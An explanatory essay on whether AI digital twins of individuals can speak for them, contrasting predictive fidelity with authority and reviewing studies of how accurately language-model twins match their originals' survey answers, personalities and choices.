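# Whether a Simulation of a Person Can Speak for That Person

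## What it takes for a simulation to speak for someone

A digital twin of a person is an AI model set up with data about one individual to answer questions or act as that individual would. The individual, living or dead, is the twin's original. Most twins today run on large language models, programs that learn to write by predicting what comes next in vast amounts of text. Survey researchers use twins to estimate how people would answer new questions. Companies let them reply to an employee's messages, and bereaved families talk to ones that imitate the dead. Bioethicists have proposed them as a guide to what an unconscious patient would want. In all these uses, someone may treat the twin's output as if the original had said or done it.

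Mark Sewards, a British Labour MP, ran into this difficulty in August 2025, on the day he launched "AI Mark", a chatbot that answers constituents aloud in a copy of his voice. *A British politician turned himself into an AI chatbot* (Min, 2025) reports that the Leeds startup Neural Voice built it from his parliamentary recordings, social media profiles and past correspondence with constituents. A journalist who questioned it for an hour that day asked about the record of earlier Labour governments. The chatbot answered that Tony Blair's decision to enter the Iraq war had divided the party, damaged public trust and made Labour more cautious about military action abroad. According to PoliticsHome's *I Spoke To Britain's First AI MP*, the real Sewards had never spoken publicly on Iraq. He explained that the chatbot was drawing on his policy positions and other responses he had fed it.

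The MP may well agree with every word of the answer, which is mild enough that plenty of Labour MPs would endorse it. But a constituent who wants to know where he stands on Iraq has heard a simulation of his voice express a view he never expressed, and it is not obvious what would make that view his.

### How developers build a twin

The simplest method is to put the personal data in the prompt, the text that a model reads before it answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, had an AI interviewer question 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. To simulate a person, they gave the model that person's transcript, about 6,500 words on average, and told it to imitate the speaker. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) gives the wording of a shorter prompt. It includes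 an instruction to simulate a particular participant, the participant's details, up to seven messages with that person's ratings, and a request to rate a new message in a way that is consistent with the earlier ratings.

Prompting captures what the person has said, with its context. It leaves out anything the person wasn't asked about, so the model fills those gaps from its general knowledge of people.

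Retrieval suits archives too large for the model to read in full for every question. The developer stores the person's documents outside the model, and a search program finds the few passages closest in meaning to each question and copies them into the prompt for the model to use in its answer. Microsoft's *Meet DigitalMe* (2026) describes an office twin that answers colleagues in Outlook and Teams on an employee's behalf, using an archive of the sites and channels that employee can open. Retrieval works well for facts and for opinions the person once wrote down, but it helps little with questions the archive doesn't cover. An office archive has a further weakness, because shared files hold what the employee could look up, which may be quite different from what the employee thinks.

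Fine-tuning changes the model itself by continuing its training on the person's own messages, essays or transcripts. The model predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the word the person used and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. After many rounds, the model has picked up the person's tone, typical sentence length and favorite phrases, but it is much less certain how much it has picked up of their opinions.

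Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried these last two methods, alone and together, in *Individual Turing Test*, using 72,652 private messages that one volunteer gave them, covering about ten years. They put 60 questions to the volunteer and to five versions of a twin, then asked seven of the volunteer's friends to rank the shuffled answers by how likely each was to be the volunteer's. Twins that combined fine-tuning with retrieved messages or a stored memory did best, and those without fine-tuning did worst. Fine-tuning helped most with small talk, while retrieval and memory helped with opinions.

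One question was whether the volunteer felt more drawn to big cities or small ones. The volunteer chose big cities because of the people one meets there. The twin with fine-tuning alone replied that the question was tough and that both had appeal, then asked the question back. This resembled ordinary chat but gave no preference. The best-ranked twin also chose big cities, but its reason was that small cities are too slow. That answer would satisfy a reader who wanted to know only which the volunteer preferred, but it would give a reader who wanted to know why a reason the volunteer did not give.

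The friends still picked out the real answers more often than the best twin's. Five strangers, given only a basic profile, preferred one of the twins to the real person. The study used one volunteer, a dozen judges and a small model, so a stronger model might well fool the friends too. The gap between the two audiences matters more here than the scores, because many people who consult a twin, such as constituents or a hospital's staff, don't know the original person and can't tell a plausible answer from a faithful one.

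No method captures everything about a person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) calls every twin "by design a lossy representation" of its original. Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani (2026), in *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor*, list some losses: private thoughts never reach the archive, transcripts omit gesture and tone of voice, and people behave differently when they know they are being recorded. A trained model also stays the same while the person changes. More data does not necessarily fix this. Guo and colleagues found that adding older messages stopped helping after about eight years' worth, perhaps because the volunteer had changed since writing the oldest ones.

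A twin can also be right for reasons that have nothing to do with its original. Annoni and colleagues imagine a twin of the philosopher Derek Parfit that correctly reports his love of photography, but only because many people of his background enjoy it, not because of his own trips to photograph Venice. Park and colleagues built their most accurate twins with a model they had also trained on other participants' answers to the same questions. That is a sensible way to improve a prediction, but it means that a twin's answers are based partly on what strangers said. AI Mark's answer on Iraq looks like another example, since a model could have written it for almost any careful Labour MP.

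### Fidelity and authority

Fidelity is how closely a twin's answers match those the person gives or would give. Authority is the standing that makes a statement or decision count as the person's own and gives other people reason to act on it as such. Even very high fidelity does not necessarily give a twin authority.

Predicting someone's choices correctly does not give you the right to make those choices for them. A stranger who studies you and correctly predicts your vote in twenty elections in a row still has no right to cast your ballot. A lawyer you appoint to settle a dispute, however, can bind you even if she misjudges you and accepts an offer you would have turned down. Under the ordinary law of agency, the settlement holds as long as she stayed within the powers you gave her.

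Although the stranger has fidelity and the lawyer has little, only the lawyer has authority. Voting and settling are acts that require the right to perform them, whereas a prediction can be true without anyone's permission. Fidelity still matters, since people look for lawyers who understand them, and when somebody must decide for a patient who cannot speak, an accurate prediction of the patient's wishes may be the best guide. But the right to decide belongs to the doctor or relative who consults the prediction.

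### Three grounds on which a twin might have authority

The most modest claim for a twin is that its answer is good evidence of the original's view. For this to be true, the twin must be accurate about this person on this kind of question, and someone must have checked how accurate it is. Its answer settles nothing until someone with the right to decide relies on it. Better evidence overrides the answer, and that is usually the person's own word, because of what philosophers call first-person authority, the special standing people have in saying what they believe, want or intend.

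The polling company Gallup has stayed within these limits. It used in-depth interviews to build simulations of roughly 1,000 members of its survey panel. It is testing how well they predict answers to new questions, and how fast their accuracy falls as the questions move away from the interview topics. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter promise that the company will never present the results as human responses, and write that simulated and human responses "are not interchangeable".

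A stronger ground is authorisation, where the original has appointed the twin to speak for them. The original must be competent, understand roughly what the twin does, and give it a task, and the twin's authority extends only as far as that task. High fidelity is prudent but, as with the lawyer, not essential. The difficulty is keeping the twin within that task, because a language model will answer nearly anything unless its developers stop it, whereas a lawyer who is unsure of her instructions can ring the client.

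Sewards plainly authorised AI Mark for some uses. He told PoliticsHome that he pictured a more useful voicemail for when his office was closed. It is hard to say whether that included discussing the Iraq war, and he seems not to have decided this in advance. After the launch-day interview, in which the chatbot also wrote a dating profile for the married MP, he said he would tighten it up. In *What ‘AI Mark’ taught me about the realities of the new technology*, Sewards later described a trade-off in which looser limits made for both useful and embarrassing conversations. He read every transcript, and after thousands of conversations he restricted the chatbot to set phrases. That gave him control over what went out in his name but removed most of what made it different from an ordinary chatbot.

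A person can also authorise a twin's statement after the fact, by accepting it as his own. This is called ratification, and Sewards's remark about where the Iraq answer came from does not amount to it. Microsoft's office twin raises the same issue. Each message opens with a label saying that it comes from the agent, so colleagues should know who wrote it, but the label does not settle whether the employee has to keep promises made in it.

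The boldest argument that a simulation can speak for a person is that it is the same as that person. If it were, it could speak for them without an accuracy score or an appointment. But "same" has two senses, which Annoni and colleagues illustrate with two children who have the same bicycle and the same mother. The bicycles are two objects of one model (qualitative identity), while the mother is one woman (numerical identity). Only numerical identity would obviously carry authority, since being just like you doesn't entitle your identical twin to sign your mortgage.

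*Digital Doppelgängers and Lifespan Extension* considers whether a chatbot that reproduces someone's style, decisions and moral judgments might extend some part of that person's life. Annoni and colleagues answer that this confuses resemblance with numerical identity, and that anyone who means numerical identity should stop saying "twin", because the word implies two individuals.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, sets consciousness aside and asks what a copy would have to reproduce for observers to be unable to tell it from the person over a long period. Style and settled dispositions are easy to copy. It is harder to reproduce the way a person changes in response to events, and the events themselves, which have lasting consequences for the person but not for a program that its owner can reset. Brunet's ideal copy would therefore diverge from the original by changing in a way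 the original might have changed. The proposal is conceptual and has not yet been tested experimentally. Even if someone built such a copy, it might disagree with the original after a year apart, and their initial likeness would not determine which of them speaks for the person.

### The argument over the word "twin"

Annoni and colleagues think the name "digital twin" does harm. The term comes from engineering, where NASA formalised it in 2010 for simulations of air vehicles. An engineering twin needs a virtual model of a physical system and a continuous stream of data from that system. A car's dashboard qualifies because it updates from sensors, but a static 3D model does not, however exact it is. Engineers judge a twin by its fidelity, which they can measure in temperatures and pressures. A language model trained on somebody's old emails usually has no continuous stream of data from that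 person, yet calling it a twin gives it the engineering models' reputation for precision. Engineers also don't mistake a model for the machine it represents, whereas a widow using a simulation of her husband may well feel that she is talking to him.

They consider three things that "twin" might mean for a person, each more demanding than the last. On a behaviourist reading, people who know the original must recognise the outputs as his or hers. A representational reading also requires access to the memories and experience that shaped the original, and a single coherent character across work, family and friends. A phenomenal reading also requires conscious experience like the original's. They argue that current models fail on all three readings.

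The conclusion that a simulation's outputs don't match the person's is the most likely to become outdated. It relies on a 2024 study in which experts and blog readers could tell a model's answers from those of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, and models have improved a great deal since. The other two failures, the lack of an inner life and the patchy memory, are more fundamental, but they undermine only the claim that the simulation is the same as the person. A person can still authorise a simulation with both failures to speak for them.

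The claim that the word "twin" misleads people is plausible but so far untested. Annoni and colleagues fear that a patient's relatives will defer to a system that imitates him even when they have information it lacks. The experiments they cite in support tested descriptions of crime. Readers favoured social reform when crime was described as a virus, and punishment when it was described as a predator. Annoni and colleagues call for studies of how users react to different labels. Critics also disagree about what is wrong with the word. The philosophers who proposed "AI SIM", short for a simulation of an individual mind, complain that "twin" suggests too little likeness, since a twin is a different person and these systems are meant to simulate one specific person. Jurčys, Fenwick and Minssen reply in *From AI SIM to AI Twinning* with a spectrum from imitation through simulation and emulation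 to replication, which would let the name vary with the system.

A simpler reply is to keep the word "twin" and adopt the engineers' test along with it. If a developer states how often a twin agrees with its original, users don't have to guess from the name how alike the two are. Such figures exist. The best twins that Park and colleagues made by prompting alone matched their originals on 72.8% of survey answers, while the originals matched their own earlier answers on 79.5% two weeks later.

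A low average error does not show that a simulation resembles a particular person, however, because a model can achieve one by giving everybody middling answers. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave several models people's Facebook posts and had them fill in a 60-item personality questionnaire as each person. The models were not consistently more accurate with the posts than without them. Errors were smallest for people near the middle of a trait's range, and the models often gave people at the extremes scores close to the middle. The models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, are now old, but it is still worth comparing any digital twin with the same model run without the personal data, and measuring its errors separately for unusual people.

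Checks like these resolve the worry about exaggerated likeness, because they let users see how accurate a twin's predictions are, whatever its makers call it. But a high score only makes the twin better evidence of what the person thinks. If AI Mark had matched Sewards on every question anyone could check, the constituent would have good reason to trust its prediction of his view on Iraq, though she would still not have a statement from him.

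## Simulations of 1,052 interviewed Americans

Much of the evidence that a twin can predict the answers of the person it simulates comes from a study in which Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans. They first posted the paper in November 2024, and it is now in its fourth version, with a new title. The current version uses the same interviews but builds the twins with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 instead of OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its main text now gives unadjusted rates of agreement, and the adjusted scores that other researchers still quote have moved to the supplement.

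### From the interview to the simulated answer

The survey firm Bovitz recruited the participants from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, race, region, education and party. The sample was close to the adult population on race but less so on education, where people without a high school diploma made up 2.3% of the sample against a target of 10.6%. The firm counted 1,458 people who finished the first round in the summer of 2024. The study includes the 1,052 who also completed the second.

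Each participant first spoke aloud with an interviewer they knew was an AI. It followed a slightly shortened script from the American Voices Project, a programme of long interviews with people across the United States. The interviewer first asked for the person's life story, then about family, neighbourhood, police, politics, race, health, religion and money. The script had 99 questions, and GPT-4o added about 82 follow-up questions per interview. If someone mentioned enjoying nature as a child in New Hampshire, it might ask about favourite trails. Park and colleagues used a script written by other researchers so that they could not tailor the interview to the tests that followed.

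Participants then answered 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' circumstances and opinions, on subjects from government spending to belief in God. They played five economic games for real money, filled in a 44-item personality questionnaire and took part in five short experiments. About two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

After the transcript, the prompt lists up to four survey questions with their answer options, and the model has to return one of the options word for word. GPT-4o had needed extra steps. It first wrote notes on each transcript in the roles of a psychologist, a behavioural economist, a political scientist and a demographer, and then reasoned through every option before choosing. These steps did not improve the newer model's predictions, so the researchers dropped them.

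They also built twins from other material for comparison. One kind received the interview and the participant's survey answers, except those it had to predict. Another received only the participant's age, gender, race, party and political ideology.

An interview can reveal the answer to a survey question, which would make the test too easy. The researchers compared all 54,694 pairings of interview and survey questions and removed 27 survey questions that nearly repeated an interview question. Leaving them in would have raised the interview twins' score by about three percentage points. On the 150 remaining multiple-choice questions, the transcript contains the person's answer about one time in ten, and contains or implies it about four times in ten. For political attitudes, the figure is closer to one in four.

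The model has to infer whatever the interview didn't cover. In one case, it inferred a participant's answer on the death penalty from their remark that they were very liberal on almost everything. The same inference would apply to millions of other liberals.

### Dividing by the person's own consistency

People do not always repeat their own answers, and it seems unfair to expect a twin to do better. Test-retest consistency is how often a person gives the same answer when asked the same question again later. In this study it averaged 79.5% over two weeks. Researchers often treat it as a ceiling on what a twin can achieve, and normalised accuracy expresses the twin's score as a fraction of that ceiling:

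normalised accuracy = (twin's rate of agreement with the original) ÷ (original's test-retest consistency)

The interview twins matched 69.4% of their originals' first-round answers, and 69.4 ÷ 79.5 is 0.87. The published ratio is 0.88 because the researchers calculate it for each participant before averaging. The figures in brackets in the table below are for the older GPT-4o twins.

| Twin built from | Survey answers matched | Survey, normalised | Personality, normalised | Games, normalised |
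|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.88 (0.83) | 0.95 (0.80) | 0.48 (0.66) |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 0.92 (0.86) | 1.00 (0.77) | 0.44 (0.48) |
| Demographics only | 60.4% | 0.77 (0.71) | 0.76 (0.55) | 0.61 (0.48) |

Some papers still cite the older figures. *Synthetic Personalities*, for example, gives 0.83 and 0.86 for the survey and 0.74 for demographics alone, which is 0.71 in the current version. Its own best twins, built from a German household survey, reached 78.8%, higher than anything in the table, but that study gives partial credit for near misses. A twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 scores 0.833 there, but would score 0 under Park and colleagues' exact-match rule.

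Guessing without knowing anything about a participant also scores well, so a twin's score of 0.88 doesn't mean that it captures 88% of the person. On 132 of the questions, Park and colleagues tried predicting that every participant would give the sample's most common answer. This matched 57.2% of answers, while participants matched their own earlier answers on 78.8%, so the method's normalised accuracy would be about 0.73. The interview twins matched 68.2% on the same questions, which is about halfway between those two figures. Much of this gain remains with a shorter interview. With 80% of each transcript deleted, accuracy on the full set of questions fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

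A twin can also score above the ceiling of 1.0. Suppose a woman says yes to a yes-or-no question 80% of the time. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. A twin that always says yes will match her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or 1.18. A twin that also said yes 80% of the time would score only 1.0. The measure therefore gives a higher score to a twin that is more decisive than its original, and the interview twins are more decisive than theirs. Across two runs, 200 of them repeated 96% of their survey answers, while the 200 people themselves repeated 80%.

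Brunet argues that over a long period a copy should match the whole spread of responses a person might give. By that standard the wavering twin is the better copy, even though the other twin predicts her answers correctly more often.

Scores can exceed 1. One of the 27 excluded questions asked whether the participant's mother had worked for at least a year while the participant was growing up. The GPT-4o twins matched 97% of the answers, for a normalised accuracy of 1.05, because participants matched their own answers less often than the twins did. The twins' information came from the interview, which had asked the same thing.

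Normalising can also hide higher error rates for particular groups. The twins were least accurate for participants who had not finished high school and for those with household incomes under $10,000, and these participants also changed their own answers most. Dividing accuracy by a lower consistency raises the score, so a twin can be wrong more often about a poor person than about a rich one and still receive the same normalised score. Anyone who consults a twin about a particular person also needs the raw error rate.

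### Personality and games

The interview twins' best result in the study, 0.95 on personality, is easy to misread. The questionnaire scores five traits from 1 to 5: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The 0.95 is based on a correlation within each person, so a twin does well if it predicts which of that person's traits are high and which are low. Many people presumably share the same broad pattern, since twins given only demographic facts also did fairly well.

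Interview twins predicted people's trait scores only somewhat better than guessing the sample average for everybody. Their average error was 0.57 points, compared with 0.65 for the guess. Participants' own scores differed from their earlier ones by 0.30. Adding the survey answers reduced the twins' error to 0.47, about halfway between the error from guessing the average and the participants' own inconsistency.

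Interviews did not improve predictions of people's choices in the economic games. In one game, the participant divides $5 with a stranger who has no say. In another, the participant decides how much of $3 to send to a partner, the researchers triple that amount, and the partner chooses how much to return. No twin that relied on prompting came closer to people's choices than guessing the average choice for each game, and using a more capable model did not change this.

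Within a single game, the interview twins barely predicted which people were more generous. Their average correlation with people's choices was 0.11, compared with 0.44 for people's own choices in a second round. The older, higher score of 0.66 came from correlating each person's choices across all five games, which mostly measures how well the twins predict which games draw larger sums.

The likely reason is that people do not tell an interviewer how they would split $5 with a stranger. The transcripts gave any basis for inferring a choice in only 5.5% of cases, and without one the model seems to use its own defaults. With no information about a person, it sent half the money in the trust game. The interview twins sent 51%, and the participants sent 68%. Even when the transcript gives no basis for a choice, the twin answers with a precise amount, and a reader cannot tell from the answer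 that it reflects almost nothing about the person.

### What a good score licenses

The study gives good reason to expect that the twin of an adult who has sat through a long interview will match about seven in ten of her answers to questions like those in the General Social Survey. She would repeat about eight in ten herself if asked again. Using the twin would be sensible for someone who needs a rough idea of her opinions and cannot reach her. Three of the researchers have since co-founded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour. Even so, they write that their findings do not establish that simulated answers can or should replace human ones.

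The evidence is much weaker for the things people most want a twin to do. In the survey the twin picks from a list, so the test doesn't measure how well it would do in a conversation, where it chooses its own words, its reasons and what to bring up, as AI Mark did in its reply about Iraq. The stakes were also low. Choices affected participants' pay only in the games, by at most $10 a round, and the twins did worst there. The survey questions come from the General Social Survey's core, which its organisers repeat because the topics stay relevant from year to year. But a new illness or a new war might lead someone to think about a question for the first time, and her old interview may be a poor guide to what she concludes. A two-week test also can't measure how accurate a twin will be after ten years.

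The participants agreed only that researchers could build models, for academic use, to simulate how they might behave or answer questions, and they can withdraw. None of them appointed a simulation to speak for them.

### When a person gives two answers

About a fifth of the survey answers changed within two weeks, as did about a quarter of the answers on confidence in institutions. A participant might report a great deal of confidence in the Supreme Court in June and hardly any in July. She may have misread the question once, never had a firm view, or changed her mind after reading about a ruling.

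In 2016 the sociologists Hout and Hastings estimated how much of the variation in people's answers to the General Social Survey is noise, using panels that had questioned the same people three times at two-year intervals. Noise makes any two rounds differ by roughly the same amount, whereas real change builds up, so the first and third rounds differ more than neighbouring ones. On 108 of the 131 questions the two studies share, Park and colleagues' participants answered more consistently over two weeks than the panels' noise alone would predict. The researchers conclude that few opinions had really changed, though some people may have remembered their first answers.

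Most of the changed answers were probably noise. But this group result doesn't show whether the woman who lost confidence in the Court really changed her mind. Her twin can't show this either, because it has no data from after the first round. Twins built from interviews and surveys matched 72.8% of first-round answers but only 70.7% of second-round ones, so they probably reflected some things specific to the day people first answered.

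When a person clicks the wrong box, her twin's prediction may well be closer to her opinion than the click. If most changes in people's answers are noise, a steady twin might even be a better guide to her real view than her latest answer. But people need to ask her to find out whether she made a mistake. She might instead explain that the ruling changed her mind, or admit that she has no settled opinion and was guessing both times. They can use her reply to decide how to treat her earlier answer.

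First-person authority does not depend on consistency. People are entitled to revise what they said, and the new statement replaces the old one even if nobody could have predicted it. A simulation that gives the same answer in June and July has run the same prediction twice without reconsidering its answer, so its consistency may suggest a firm opinion that the person does not hold.

Developers could reduce that last problem by having twins report probabilities instead of single answers. Park and colleagues tested this and found the probabilities well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. If a twin gives "hardly any" a 55% chance, the reader at least knows not to rely on that answer. The reader still can't tell whether the doubt comes from missing data or from the woman being undecided. Asking her a second question will usually answer this,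 as long as she can be reached. It is much harder to resolve when years have passed and a person whose wishes seem to have changed can no longer explain them, as happens in dementia.

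## Nineteen studies that compared people with their twins

Park and colleagues tested their interview twins mainly on questions from one long-running opinion survey. A harder test is to design new studies after collecting the data for the twins, then run those studies on the twins and the people they simulate. Peng, Gui and colleagues did this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), with 19 studies on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. A twin built from more than 500 of a person's earlier answers was only slightly more accurate than the same language model with no information about the person. The work has since appeared in *Science Advances*, according to Scimex's *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

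### The data behind the twins

The twins came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that several of the same researchers had collected. It contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions, which took each person about two and a half hours over four rounds. More than half the questions come from personality tests. The others cover demographics, reasoning ability, economic preferences, well-known experiments on biases in judgement, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price.

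The fourth round repeated 88 earlier questions to measure how consistently people answered. Twins built from the remaining answers scored 71.7% on the repeated questions, with partial credit for near misses. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) report in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that this was about 88% of the score people got when their new answers were compared with their earlier ones. Park and colleagues now report about the same normalised accuracy for their interview twins.

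The first test of Twin-2K-500, however, did not compare the twins with simpler ones that had only demographic facts. Many of its questions also came from famous experiments, which may have been described in the model's training data.

### What the new studies found

Between April and June 2025, 1,784 people from the dataset took part in at least one of the new studies. Peng and colleagues then gave the same questionnaires to the twins. Each twin was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prompted with about 128,000 characters of one person's earlier answers. The researchers had registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as how willing someone was to share a particular article or apply for a particular job.

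The studies scored the twins on accuracy and correlation. Accuracy is one minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a fraction of the length of the scale. Correlation is calculated separately for each outcome and measures whether people who gave higher answers also had twins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 0 means no such relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

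| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

An accuracy of 0.748 is less impressive than it sounds, because random answers score 0.629. Twins given the full record were 0.014 more accurate than the model with no personal information, but only 0.002 more accurate than the demographic twins, a difference that could easily be chance. The full record improved the correlation more, but Peng and colleagues point out that 0.197 is about as strong as the link between height and intelligence.

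The researchers also tried GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the dataset. The highest correlation, 0.232, came from the ordinary GPT-4.1 with its randomness set to zero. All of these models are now old, and Park and colleagues' twins improved with a newer model, so repeating the 19 studies today might give better figures.

### How high accuracy and weak correlation fit together

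Suppose 80% of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answer 90% of the time. A twin that answers yes for everybody matches 80% of the answers, so its normalised accuracy is 0.80 / 0.90, or 0.89. That is as good as the score of the Twin-2K-500 twins, even though this twin contains no information about any individual.

Correlation shows the problem with measuring twins by accuracy. If the share of yes answers stays at 80%, then 75% of people say yes both times and 15% say no both times, which gives a correlation of 0.69 between the two rounds. The constant twin's answers never vary, so they cannot track any difference between people. Yet the constant twin is only ten percentage points less accurate than a person's own earlier answer, which does carry information about that person.

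Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, made almost the same comparison with real data. For each person in Twin-2K-500, they predicted the average answer that the other participants gave to the same question. These predictions were 92.6% as accurate as people were at repeating their own earlier answers, compared with 89.0% for the twins. The averages also beat the language models in the paper's three other datasets, including the 19 new studies.

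The comparison puts the twins at a slight disadvantage, because the averages come from people who have already answered the question, while a twin's main attraction is that it can answer questions nobody has been asked. But it does show that a score of 89% is not evidence that a twin has captured anything specific to its person. Other tests had similar results. In *PrivacySIM* (2026), which tested predictions of people's privacy choices, the most common answer was right 48.8% of the time and the best model 40.4%, although the most common answer was calculated partly from the tested people's own answers. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that models reproduced the spread of answers in a group much more easily than the answers of individuals. On individual answers, the models at best tied with simple statistical baselines.

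Correlation can also rise while accuracy hardly changes. One of the 19 studies asked people how much they felt they lacked control. Replacing demographic twins with full ones raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555, but raised accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907. Peng and colleagues explain this with an example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. Every answer is one point off, but the full twins rank the two people correctly.

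A company deciding which customers to approach first could use a ranking like that. It is less useful to someone who wants to know what one person thinks, because the twin of the person who said 4 answers 5. Peng and colleagues suggest thinking of these systems as "comparative profiles" instead of faithful twins.

### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues then found five patterns in the errors. One, which they call insufficient individuation, was that the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Giving the model over 500 of a person's answers shifted its answers somewhat, but they remained closer to those it gives with no personal information (0.175 away on average, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1) than to the person's own (0.252 away).

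Much of that movement was stereotyping. The full twins' answers were just 0.132 away from those of twins given only demographic facts. So even when the model has a long record of a churchgoing Republican's personal answers, it responds much as it would for any churchgoing Republican of the same age, income and region.

The third distortion, representation bias, is that twins were more accurate for some groups than for others. Peng and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each twin's accuracy from 61 demographic indicators. It predicted higher accuracy for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate political views and moderate religious attendance. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found no large differences in accuracy by gender, age or type of household in a Dutch survey panel.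 The two results are compatible because the Dutch comparison did not cover education, income or politics.

The twins' answers also differed from their originals' answers in consistent ideological directions. The twins were more likely to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, and expressed more willingness to pay taxes to improve everyone's health care. Their answers were also more accepting of hiring algorithms and rated online ad targeting as less intrusive. This suggests that a twin would poorly predict whether its original is comfortable with technology such as digital twins.

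Peng and colleagues call the last distortion hyper-rationality. When questions had a correct answer, the twins tended to give it, whether or not the person knew it. Zhang and Ma measured this in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), using Twin-2K-500 and several newer models. In a vaccination scenario designed to reveal a bias towards doing nothing, about 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine, compared with between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins, depending on the model. Another task gave people a misleading number before asking them to estimate how many countries there are in Africa. Twins running on Qwen 2.5 Max gave the correct answer, 54, in 99.95% of cases.

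A twin that makes a human mistake may not have learned it from the person. People tend to stick with the default option, and Peng and colleagues' twins showed this tendency strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new experiment on the same effect. The model's training data probably included descriptions of the classic experiment.

### What the twins miss about a person

Weak correlations have two possible causes. People's answers might be so erratic that nobody could predict them, or the answers might be stable and the twins might miss what is stable about them. Ahn and colleagues separated these by using the questions that Twin-2K-500 participants answered twice. They split each answer into four parts:

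answer = average answer to the question + the person's general tendency + the person's particular reaction to this question + noise

The general tendency is how far a person's answers are above or below other people's across all questions. The particular reaction is whatever else in their answers stays the same when they answer again. Ahn and colleagues give the example of someone who likes jazz more than most people do but dislikes coriander.

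Noise accounted for 38.8% of the variation around the averages, and general tendencies for 6.4%. The remaining 54.8% came from particular reactions. The twins captured about a tenth of that part, while a person's own earlier answer to the same question captured 58% of it. So most of what the twins missed was a stable part of the person that could in principle be predicted.

The twins captured a little information about the individuals. In the 19 new studies, the best version, which used the full record, explained 4.4% of the variation around the averages, twice the 2.2% explained by demographic twins. When Ahn and colleagues randomly reassigned the twins' answers to other participants, the share explained fell to almost nothing.

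Fine-tuning made the twins look more realistic but predict individuals less well. It raised the spread of their answers in the 19 studies from 63% of the human spread to 93%, but the share of variation they explained through particular reactions fell from 4.3% to 1.7%. The fine-tuned twins differed from one another about as much as people do, but more often in the wrong ways, so judging them by how varied and lifelike they seemed would have favored the less predictive version.

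Wang and colleagues likewise found that twins matched groups better than individuals. They used 12 experiments from Twin-2K-500 to test whether researchers could question fewer people if they added answers from twins. One experiment tested framing, the tendency to choose differently when the same outcomes appear as gains or as losses. The twins reproduced the average effect quite well, at 0.94 standard deviations compared with 0.76 for people. Within each version of the question, though, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003, so the twins did not help predict who would answer differently from the rest.

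The median correlation across the 12 experiments was 0.028 and the highest was 0.26. The largest possible reduction in the statistical variance of a result is roughly the square of the correlation, so even a correlation of 0.26 would reduce the variance by less than 7%, equivalent to adding about 72 people to a study of 1,000. Replacing even a tenth of the participants would require a correlation above about 0.32, however many twins the researchers added.

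The twins fall short partly because the records lack the information needed to predict the new answers. Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical program on the same records, together with other people's answers to each new question. Even with 650 people to learn from, its correlation stayed below 0.29. Answers to hundreds of questions about personality and reasoning are apparently of little use in predicting whether someone would share a particular news article. The language model may also leave some information unused, since a simple regression that Ahn and colleagues fitted to the records explained 9% of the variation in the new studies, about twice as much as the twins. However, the regression also had the advantage of learning from other people's answers.

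### Where individual prediction improved

Twins do better when the record contains something close to the new question. Ahn and colleagues included ten questions about whether people supported particular policies. On these, the twins' predictions of how each person would react to particular questions explained 13.4% of the variation around the averages, compared with 0.4% on the other questions. Similar overlap may also explain why Park and colleagues' interview twins did better on their opinion survey than always guessing the most common answer.

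The relevance of the information about a person seems to matter more than the amount. Zhang and Ma predicted people's answers to a personality questionnaire from different selections of their other answers. A selection closely related to personality did nearly as well as the whole record, and much better than demographic facts alone. Jia and colleagues found a smaller gain from retrieving relevant answers in the Dutch panel. GPT-5.4 exactly matched 47.8% of answers with no information about the person, 50.7% with background facts, and 53.1% with a summary of past answers plus the past answers closest in meaning to each new question.

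In *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins*, Deng, Ye and Candogan (2026) automated the search for relevant answers. Their system used 20 people's decisions about whether to buy 20 products to select seven earlier answers, four about how freely the person spends and three about whether they prefer distinctive brands. It also wrote a rule for when each answer should affect the prediction. One participant, for example, avoided mainstream brands. The twin with the full record predicted that this person would buy a $12.98 pack of Great Value chicken wings, while the twin with the seven answers and the rule correctly predicted that they would not.

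This method raised accuracy on 30 new people and 20 new products from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round of answers and from 55.8% to 62.6% in the next. People agreed with their own earlier decisions 85% of the time. The method detected no personal signal in questions about biases in judgement, so to date it has worked only for shopping.

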